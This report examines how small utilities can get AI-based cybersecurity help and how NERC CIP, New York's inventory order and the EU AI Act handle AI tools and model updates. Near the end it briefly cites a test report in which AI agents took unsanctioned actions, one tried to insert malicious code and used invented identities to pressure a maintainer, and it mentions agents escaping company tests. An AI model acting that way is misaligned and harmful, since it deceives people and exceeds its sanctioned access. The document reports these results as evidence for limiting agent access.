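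The order contains no new money for utilities. It depends on funds Congress has already provided, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. It also directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI that finds software flaws, but those grants would go to applicants developing such tools, so a town that only wants to use one would not qualify.

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It addresses the problem, made worse by AI scanning, of several companies scanning the same program and reporting the same flaw to its maintainers. Gold Eagle coordinates the scanning, confirms that reported flaws are real, ranks them, and helps organise the writing and distribution of patches. S&P Global (2026) reports that the clearinghouse uses frontier models such as Mythos.

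A town utility could benefit without an AI model of its own, since it would receive corrected software from its supplier and, if the clearinghouse works well, advice on which corrections matter most. It would gain more if Gold Eagle sped up repairs than if it only sorted reports. Maintainers already fix flaws far more slowly than Anthropic reports them, and better sorting alone would not make those repairs faster.

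The White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws but did not say how many. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, notes that the system was not open to the public and that its access rules were unclear. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, points out that the order's scheme for early access to new models is separate and has its own 60-day timetable. A utility that wants to try a model before its general release would therefore have to use that scheme, in which developers and the government jointly choose "trusted partners".

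### The public power accelerator

Public power utilities belong to towns, cities and other public bodies. The American Public Power Association (APPA) developed its accelerator with Department of Energy money. Under a cooperative agreement, APPA received $4 million from a fund that the 2021 infrastructure law created for rural, municipal and small investor-owned utilities.

Through the American Public Power Association's (APPA) Cybersecurity Accelerator Program, a utility applies for an evaluation of its IT and OT security, including its policies and everyday practices, and can earn a gold, platinum or diamond designation. Rob Denaburg, APPA's senior manager for cybersecurity, says in *Cybersecurity Accelerator Program Allows Public Power Utilities to Benchmark Efforts* that participants can compare themselves with similar utilities and see where to improve. SecureWorld's *Defending the Grid*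 calls this "gamifying maturity". APPA extended the first deadline from the end of June to the end of July so that more utilities could take part, and planned to announce the designations in September.

The accelerator gives utilities a diagnosis but no AI tools. That is the right place for many small utilities to start, because a scan is of little use to an operator that does not know what equipment it has. However, awards may mostly attract utilities that expect to do well, and the weakest have the least to gain from publicity. The outcomes APPA lists so far are a baseline study of the sector, a review of existing assessment methods and the accelerator itself, none of which shows that utilities have become harder to attack.

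Other parts of the same effort address the staff shortage more directly. Utilities can apply for money towards training and join a mutual assistance scheme in which electricity companies lend each other security experts during an incident. Joining is free and no member has to send anyone, but a utility that receives help reimburses the helper's costs. The scheme could matter a good deal because incident response companies turned away victims without contracts in the autumn, though in a wave of attacks members would also need their experts at their own companies.

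In another project with APPA, the Department of Energy set out to pay 80% of the cost of newly installed security technology and to develop an analyst who could support a group of small utilities in a state or region. The shared analyst may be worth more to these utilities than the subsidy, since none of them could afford to hire one alone.

### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI's Daybreak gives security staff access to its models for defensive work once the company has verified their identity and purpose. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's general models for common tasks, and Daybreak Red offers specialised hacking models to organisations that pass a further approval. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, starting in the United States, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026. It aims for organisations to use the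 full amount within six months, by early March 2027.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit towards OpenAI's own products. A utility can use it to have a model review old code, investigate suspicious activity or test a fix, but not to pay for a technician or a new firewall.

Small operators would struggle to use $1 billion of credit. A small water utility writes almost no software, so it has little code for a model to read. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) announced a related offer with Amazon Web Services of up to $25 million for essential services, at $50,000 per eligible customer, enough for 500 customers. At that rate, $1 billion would cover 20,000 organisations, ten times the 2,000 that Daybreak had approved by September. Unless OpenAI signs up small operators very quickly, larger organisations will probably use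 most of the credit.

OpenAI's own evidence of demand also points to larger companies. It said that utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half the US population, attended a meeting in early September. As Help Net Security observes, that figure measures attendance, not use of the tools. A few dozen big power companies could account for most of the population served.

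A smaller offer seems to have suited water utilities better. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. According to OpenAI, the teams that used it reviewed system settings as well as code, and developed and tested patches without interrupting the water supply. Reviewing settings is the useful part for a small operator, because its own staff can fix a default password or an open remote connection.

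### Results by December

OpenAI has not said how many utilities took up the water offer or how many flaws they fixed. The best test of the larger programme should be a six-month pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which state and local governments, public hospitals and public utilities share warnings and get help with incidents. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, chose participants that differ in size, region and level of security. The participants get training and hands-on help in using OpenAI's models to find and rank weaknesses, and the centre has promised to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot.

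In early December, halfway through, no results seem to have appeared, and OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the group. A useful report would give how many findings participants fixed and how many staff hours this took, with separate figures for the smallest members.

The published results come from national and European agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all four of which have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws from this review and confirmed 95% of them. CERT Polska, Poland's response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network routers. MikroTik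 released fixes, which the Polish team confirmed stopped attacks it had already observed.

These agencies employ skilled researchers, who directed the work and tested the findings on real systems, so their success is weak evidence that a town clerk with a subscription could do the same. The Polish case is still encouraging for small operators because one capable team did the difficult work and every owner of the affected routers could install the result. Gold Eagle could work the same way.

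Programmes that give operators someone to talk to have attracted some interest. The Water Watch Center opened in August, and by 23 November it had signed up utilities in 26 states and heard from more than 100 water systems (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is a reasonable start for three months, but fewer than one in a thousand American water systems had made contact.

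### Cost recovery

Even a rich utility may hesitate to buy AI tools because it cannot simply raise its prices to pay for them. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Mak that utilities differ from big banks and "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology".

A privately owned American electric utility usually has a local monopoly, so a state commission sets its prices. The company files a request, shows what it spends and why, and faces questions from consumer groups and large customers. The commission then decides which costs customers should bear. Shareholders pay any costs it considers unreasonable.

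The delay matters as much as the risk of refusal. Suppose a company starts spending $1 million a year on AI testing, and its new prices take effect two years later. Unless the commission allowed for the cost in advance, shareholders will have paid $2 million by then. Commissions also typically let a company earn a profit on equipment it owns but only recover the cost of services it buys. An AI subscription is a service, so a utility may have a financial reason to prefer a firewall it can own, even when the subscription would do more for security.

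The company also has to prove that the tool is worth buying. This is hard because there is no record of attacks that never happened, and a utility cannot list its weaknesses in a public filing. A free trial could help by letting the company show the commission, in confidence, what the tool found and what its staff fixed.

McCarrick's argument applies better to the companies that heard OpenAI's sales pitch than to the operators with the greatest need. Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy, which are among the largest power companies in the country, attended Sam Altman's meeting with electricity executives in September. A municipal utility usually answers to a city council or an elected board, so it can often approve a new tool faster than Duke can. Paying for the tool is harder, because few households would share the bill and the council or board would have to explain the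 higher water prices to them.

### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure and the Energy Department

Large companies have also organised among themselves. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure now has nearly 50 members in six sectors, including Duke Energy, NextEra Energy, American Electric Power and Southern California Edison, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. The members compare shared weaknesses, study how a failure in one sector would affect others, and support government work on security. Gordon Smith, the acting chief executive, says the group brings practical experience and technical expertise to cross-industry efforts.

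T&D World illustrates the danger with an attack on Stadtwerke Landsberg, a municipal utility in Germany, in which intruders encrypted the business IT systems. A utility of that size would be unlikely to belong to the alliance, a group of very large companies that has announced no money or tools for smaller operators. Smaller operators may benefit indirectly if they buy from the same equipment makers as Southern Company, which, unlike a town utility, is a big enough customer to insist on better products.

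Andrew McClure, who heads the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, told a conference in Washington on 10 September, "Nobody's coming to save us, right? It's just us", according to MeriTalk. He was urging security companies and other private partners to build products and help with the work, and his office also pays for APPA's accelerator. McClure said that everything the office does will be "with an eye toward commercialization", which suggests that much of the government's research will reach small operators as products they have to buy.

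Some of that research is far from being a product. AI-FORTS, the department's programme on AI and energy security, began in 2024. ExecutiveGov reports that in one of its projects, Sandia National Laboratories cut the time needed to prepare energy-system data from about two months to a few hours, and detected and located cyber threats with 95% accuracy. The meaning of that percentage matters to a small operator because, if the system wrongly flagged 5% of normal events, a utility with 1,000 events a day would get about 50 false alarms daily and need someone to check them.

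The Department of Energy also tests AI made by others. Its *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a system for testing language models and AI agents in simulated power and OT environments. Small utilities cannot run such tests themselves, so they would gain a lot if the department published results for named products.

### Staff, sales and what happens when the credits end

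Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* raises the most serious objection to these programmes, which is that access and training do not solve problems operators have had for decades, and many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. Staff time also runs out quickly. For example, if a town's only IT employee can spare five hours a week, that makes 130 hours over a six-month subsidy. If each finding takes two hours to confirm and fix, the employee can deal with 65, so a scan that reports 300 would leave 235 open.

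OpenAI's approach is to add training and hands-on help, and the MS-ISAC pilot will show how much that helps. Project Watershed 250 offers more direct support. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* says participating utilities will get "hands-on remediation support", meaning people who help with the repairs. The difficulty is scale, because Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants, and the pilot lasts six months.

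West Yost's *AI Guardrails #4*, from a consultancy that advises water utilities, offers another reply. It argues that many smaller utilities have no security operations centre, so even imperfect AI analysis might improve on what they have. This is convincing for work such as explaining an alert or checking a firewall's settings, where an error usually wastes an hour. It is much less convincing for changes to a pump controller, because an employee who cannot judge the advice could stop the water supply by following it.

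The companies that give the help also gain customers. OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment the day it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it rates as "Critical" for hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Because OpenAI sets the price of its own credits, its real cost is presumably well below $1 billion. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that the companies taking part in Texas include Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks. The help still has value, and a utility with no budget has few other offers. OpenAI has also published the design of its system for finding and fixing flaws, which others can adapt, and the Center for Internet Security's guidance may help utilities that choose a different supplier.

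Utilities that come to depend on free tools will have to pay to keep using them when the free period ends. OpenAI's billion is due to run out by March, and the Amazon credits expire on 31 March 2027. A week after announcing the billion, OpenAI offered verified government bodies, including local and tribal ones, Daybreak Blue at half the standard price and Daybreak Red at the full price. A city-owned utility might qualify as part of its city government, but a small private water company would not.

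The lasting benefit therefore depends on what a utility does with the free months. Corman's project, UnDisruptable27, looks for familiar and affordable ways to protect the most important water utilities against destructive attacks before a possible conflict in 2027. Changing a default password and taking a controller off the public internet both fit that description, and they keep working without a subscription. Constant monitoring by an AI model stops when the credits run out, so a town that wants it should show its council the full price before the trial begins.

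## AI inside the operator's own systems, under security rules

Utilities were using AI in their own operations before anyone offered them subsidised models. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists uses such as forecasting demand and weather, managing trees near power lines, and coordinating many small power sources. In New York, utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and the state's power authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up grid capacity for very large customers. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers.

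CISOs have to decide what each of these tools may connect to. Some of those decisions fall under mandatory security rules, which are mostly written for systems that change when their owner installs something.

### Advice and control

When a forecast only advises a person, that person usually has time to correct it. If a model predicts a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts for tomorrow and is 200 megawatts too low, a scheduler can compare the forecast with a similar day last week and keep a spare plant ready. If the same model started and stopped generators by itself, the first sign of the error might be a power shortage.

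In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies distinguish between AI systems that advise engineers and those that directly influence control. Engineers can put an advisory system's recommendations through their existing change process. The agencies are more cautious about systems that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. For these systems, they want safety thresholds or independent sensors to bring in a person. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a standing connection into it. They also want operators to decide in advance how poor a system's output must be before conventional automation or manual control takes over.

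Staff can take manual control only if they still know how. The agencies warn that relying heavily on AI erodes those skills, and suggest training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, since staff who trust the predictions may inspect the generator less often.

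Some advisory tools have nearly as much influence as control systems. A control room may receive more alarms than anyone can read, so a tool that sorts them determines which ones the operator sees. An operator who can reject the tool's bad recommendations still cannot respond to an alarm that never appears on the screen.

### What NERC CIP-010 records

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory security standards, known as NERC CIP, for the North American bulk power system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. CIP-010 is the standard on configuration changes.

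Under CIP-010-4, the version now in force, a utility keeps a record of each covered system's approved state, called a configuration baseline, which includes the operating system and installed software. MRO, the regional reliability body for the Midwest, also lists custom software, open network ports and security patches in its guide to an earlier version. Staff must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and check that it has not weakened required security controls. They then have 30 days to update the record, according to myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3*.

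According to *CIP-010-4 R1* (Ferris, 2025), staff must also verify who supplied the software and that nobody has tampered with it for many software changes, where the supplier offers a way to do so. This check can catch a forged update, but a genuine update will pass no matter how much it changes the tool's judgement.

Keirsten Brager describes the resulting gap in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*. A supplier may switch on an extra feature in an approved product, or staff may give an approved tool access to more data. A supplier may also update the model behind a tool, which changes the recommendations operators see but not the baseline. Any of these changes may bypass the people who approve changes. The text of the standard supports Brager's point.

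Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) notes that CIP-015, a newer standard on monitoring inside a utility's network, uses a different kind of baseline, a record of normal traffic. That record could reveal that someone had connected a tool to a new data source, but probably not that a new model was exchanging the same data over the same connection.

### The next version of the standard

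FERC (2026) approved the next version in March, as part of a package meant to help utilities use virtual machines and other new technology. The package moves change management beyond a fixed baseline. It becomes mandatory at the start of the first quarter that follows 24 months after the order took effect, which works out to July 2028. Utilities can adopt it earlier by notifying their regional body.

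NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires utilities to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of security controls, such as malicious code detection or security alerts, and then verify that those controls still work. This covers more than the old list of software and ports, but an alarm-sorting assistant is not a security control.

The new version will therefore be stricter about some AI tools that protect a control centre than about AI tools that advise the people running it. If a supplier changes the model inside an intrusion detector, the utility may have to authorise the change and check the result, but CIP-010-5 may require nothing when the change is to a model that ranks equipment alarms.

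CIP-010-5 applies only to systems that NERC's rules classify as high or medium impact, and NERC found that most OT on the bulk power system is now outside those classes. An advisory tool may also fall outside the standard, because a device is covered only if its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Brager recommends that utilities inventory every AI tool, whether or not the CIP standards cover it.

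### A worked example with an alarm-sorting assistant

In this invented example, a high-impact control centre receives 1,200 equipment alarms a day. An AI assistant running on the supplier's computers reads a one-way copy of the alarms and marks each as urgent, worth checking or routine. Operators see the first two groups, and the routine alarms go into a file that staff rarely open.

In March, engineers test the assistant on old alarms, including 20 that preceded real equipment faults. It marks none of the 20 as routine. Overall it marks 60% of alarms as routine, so operators have 480 a day to look at.

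On 9 June the supplier replaces the model with one designed to raise fewer false alarms. The share of alarms marked routine rises to 80%, and operators are pleased to see only 240 alarms a day. But the new model marks as routine 15% of the alarms that precede real faults, especially cooling warnings that appear and clear by themselves. If the centre gets 40 alarms a year that precede real faults, operators will miss about six of them.

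Nothing has changed on the utility's own computers. The display program has the same version number, the same ports are open, and the 35-day check finds no unauthorised changes. The committee that approves changes has nothing to review because nobody has submitted a request. In August, a transformer's cooling warning is filed as routine, and the transformer shuts down five hours later.

The supplier could instead have delivered the model as software to install on the utility's server. The installation would then have entered the change process, but the mandatory checks would still have covered security controls, not whether the assistant could recognise a failing transformer. To close the gap that Ampyx describes, the utility therefore has to learn of the update and then test the tool on the job it does.

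### Controls that would catch the update

CISA and its partners recommend contracts that disclose how AI is built into products, operator control over whether AI features are on, statistical checks on output, and logs of a system's inputs and outputs. Brager would extend change control to models, prompts, data sources, integrations and permissions.

| Control | Effect in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
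| Contract requiring notice of updates and the utility's consent | Engineers can test the new model before 9 June | The supplier may stop supporting the old model |
| Model version and settings added to the baseline | A new version triggers a change request | Depends on the supplier reporting the version |
| Repeat test on the 20 old fault alarms | 96% chance of exposing at least one miss | Weak against small declines |
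| Daily chart of the share marked routine | The jump from 60% to 80% shows the next day | Misses an update that hides different alarms but the same number |
| Fixed list of alarms that always reach operators | Cooling warnings stay on the screen | Someone has to choose the list and maintain it |
| Log of alarms, rankings and model version | Investigators can explain the August failure | Works only after the event |

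The 96% assumes that the new model misses 15% of fault alarms independently, so it would catch all 20 only about 4% of the time. If it missed 2%, the same test would reveal a problem only a third of the time. Engineers should therefore add every new fault to the test set.

Reading a sample of routine alarms would do little, because staff who read 30 of the 960 each day have about a 3% chance of seeing any particular one. The daily chart and the fixed list are better places to start because the utility can run both without the supplier's help. The contract clause is more useful in the long run, but a utility may have to wait until the contract is up for renewal to add it.

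Freezing the model also has risks, because a supplier's update may fix a security flaw or enable the model to recognise a kind of fault it previously missed. Operators should therefore test updates quickly rather than refuse them.

### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies within 60 days. Many of these companies' systems are outside NERC CIP, which covers only the bulk power system.

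Utility Dive called this an audit in its headline, which quoted the phrase "growing dependency". The order opens an inquiry in which utilities report on themselves, and the commission will then compare their procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The commission is concerned about invented answers, bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it would "continue to evaluate opportunities" as the technology evolves.

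The commission defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This covers both demand forecasting software and software that opens a circuit breaker, so the definition is useful for finding AI tools but poorly suited to ranking them. The inventories will be most useful if they also record whether each system can act on equipment and whether its supplier can change it without the operator's permission.

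A written policy may not match what happens in a control room, and an inventory filed in November will miss a model update made in December. But the commission could still learn things that no single utility can, such as whether several utilities depend on the same supplier.

### RAND's three dimensions of fragility

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* covers dependence on shared suppliers, among other subjects. RAND Europe is working with AISI on a framework for monitoring how AI affects the resilience of essential services. It is examining energy and water in detail, and food and telecommunications more briefly. It is using published evidence, interviews, surveys and future scenarios, and is checking the framework in workshops with operators and regulators.

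The framework separates three dimensions:

- the extent of exposure to AI
- the sources of AI-related fragility
- the maturity of the measures that manage the risk

In the hypothetical control centre, exposure would mean how many alarms pass through the assistant and how many other utilities use it. Fragility would come partly from reliance on one supplier and from operators who have lost the habit of reading every alarm. Maturity would depend on whether staff could detect the bad update and go back to sorting alarms by hand.

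Keeping the dimensions apart avoids the common mistake of treating heavy use of AI as dangerous in itself. A large utility with ten AI tools and a practised manual fallback may be safer than a small one with a single tool that nobody knows how to replace. Exposure is much easier to count than maturity, as Kiteworks' and Bridewell's surveys suggested, so the framework's value will depend on whether operators give honest evidence about their fallbacks. If 30 utilities used the same alarm assistant, the June update could hide the same kind of warning in all their control rooms at once, and each utility might see only what looked like an isolated transformer failure.

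### NERC's ranking of AI risks

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), published in January, assesses whether the CIP standards still provide enough protection. It ranks 22 security risks, with supply chain attacks first and attacks on AI tools 21st. "Regulatory lag", the risk that slow or uncertain rules delay better security technology, ranks last.

The two lowest-ranked risks, attacks on AI tools and regulatory lag, got the same scores for impact and existing protection. They differed only in likelihood, where attacks on AI tools scored 2.25 out of five and regulatory lag scored 1.5. The likelihood score depends partly on historical precedent, and speculative or highly novel risks get the lowest mark for that. Few control rooms have adopted AI, so there can hardly be a long record of attacks on it, and the method therefore pushes AI down the list. NERC describes the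 scores as rough categories rather than precise rankings.

NERC also surveyed the industry in July 2025, a year before AI agents escaped from company tests. Respondents ranked attacks on AI tools 18th and regulatory lag 20th. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks to rank.

The AI risk that NERC assessed was sabotage, in which someone poisons the training data of a voltage control system. NERC did not assess the risk of a well-intentioned update that makes a tool worse. It matched the AI risk with only one control, incident response plans. It judged change management useful against 14 other risks but not this one, although the June update bypassed that process.

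None of NERC's recommendations is specific to AI. They start with stronger logins for remote access to low-impact systems, encryption on public networks, and a higher priority for rules on cloud services. That order looks sound after an autumn in which attackers relied heavily on stolen credentials and exposed systems. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice-president quoted by the American Public Power Association, said the operating environment was changing faster than the standards.

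### European duties for safety components

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on suppliers. It classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. The law's explanatory recitals give the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary demand forecast is probably not a safety component either, while whether an alarm sorter is one would depend on its stated purpose.

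Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Each system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Operators must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

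The Act also requires a new assessment if a change that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. In the invented example, the supplier would have to decide whether the June update was such a change. Suppliers of infrastructure systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a wrong decision may not be discovered until something fails.

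An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly, so a European utility that buys an alarm assistant in 2027 may get none of this protection unless it writes similar terms into the contract.

### Reporting an AI failure in the United States

American power companies already report cyber incidents under another standard, CIP-008-6. These reports go to CISA and to the E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing warnings, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2026). Utilities report events that disturb the grid on separate forms.

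RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) reports that NERC received one qualifying incident report under the standard in 2025, and that the number of reports was still falling. This is weak evidence that few attacks took place, because the standard covers a narrow class of systems and events. It concerns malicious or suspicious acts, so the utility in the invented example, which nobody attacked, would have no cyber incident to report. It would report the transformer failure only if the failure disturbed the grid enough.

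The broader Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to write rules requiring covered companies in many sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the rules in 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. These rules are also designed for cyber incidents, not for tools whose performance declines without anyone noticing.

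The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers serious incidents whether or not anyone intended harm. Once the high-risk duties apply, a supplier will have at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The shorter outage in the example might not qualify. American operators have few formal ways to learn that another utility's assistant has started hiding alarms, and would depend on the supplier or voluntary sharing.

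### Adopting too early and waiting too long

NERC uses a hypothetical case to illustrate the danger of waiting, in which a large utility cancels a cloud-based security tool while it awaits guidance on the CIP standards. Intruders then remain undetected in a large company's networks for more than 200 days and trigger a loss of load at peak demand. NERC gives no real example, and there may never be a good one, because a company that cancels a purchase seldom learns what the tool would have caught. This lack of evidence is part of the reason regulatory lag ranks low.

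Utilities hesitate because software that monitors access to covered systems can itself be subject to the CIP standards. If a supplier runs that software in the cloud, the utility may be unable to show auditors who can reach the hardware or who approved a model update. Bridewell's respondents named regulation more often than any other motive for improving security, so unclear rules may slow a programme as much as clear ones speed it up.

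The 2026 changes to NERC's security rules give utilities less reason to wait when the AI tool runs on their own equipment. The new version accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, and computer-generated proof that security controls still work. A utility that adopts the new version early could let an AI detector update often, if it tests the detector each time.

The new standards let owners choose an equally effective alternative for "black box" devices that cannot do what the standards require. A utility might try to use this exception for an AI model it cannot inspect. FERC, worried about a loss of oversight, ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception and require companies to report its use.

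Cloud tools are harder to use under the security rules. NERC is exploring a separate "100-series" of CIP standards for cloud and other outside services, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as a parallel and more flexible model. An informal comment period ran until 21 August, according to Buchanan. Enforceable rules could still be years away, and waiting that long for better detection looks unwise after the autumn attacks.

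The risks of moving too early are more visible. In the SANS Institute's survey, a quarter of respondents with working industrial AI did not know whether it could write to control systems. Brager also cites an August 2026 AISI report that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, but a person refused the code. Because these were hacking tests, the rate does not carry over to a utility's maintenance tool, but the results are a reason to limit what any agent can access.

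The balance between the two errors differs from tool to tool.

| Tool | Cost of waiting | Cost if the tool goes wrong | Reasonable course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads copies of security logs | Intruders go unnoticed for longer | Wasted staff time, or false reassurance | Adopt now, keep existing alerts |
| Software that blocks traffic on the office network | Staff may take an hour to act | Interrupted office work | Start with a few reversible actions |
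| Assistant that sorts control-room alarms | Operators stay overloaded | Missed equipment faults | Run it beside the full alarm list first |
| AI that changes equipment settings | Some lost efficiency | Damage, outage or injury | Wait for plant-specific tests and independent safety limits |

A detector that reads copied logs can make mistakes without affecting a turbine, so a CISO has little reason to hold it to the standard of a control system. GE Vernova's controls, such as human authority over production decisions and monitoring for drift, better suit the lower half of the table. Energy Central's *AI and critical infrastructure*, an opinion piece, likewise argues that regulators should not govern how developers train models and need only four rules for critical infrastructure. Limits on what a tool may do also still apply after a model update, while a rule about the model itself might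 not.

Whichever AI tool a company adopts first, it can easily test whether staff can still work without it. For example, a control centre can turn off its alarm assistant for one shift a month and see whether operators can handle the full list of alarms. If they can't, the company already depends on the assistant and should have a second way of sorting alarms before the supplier's next update.
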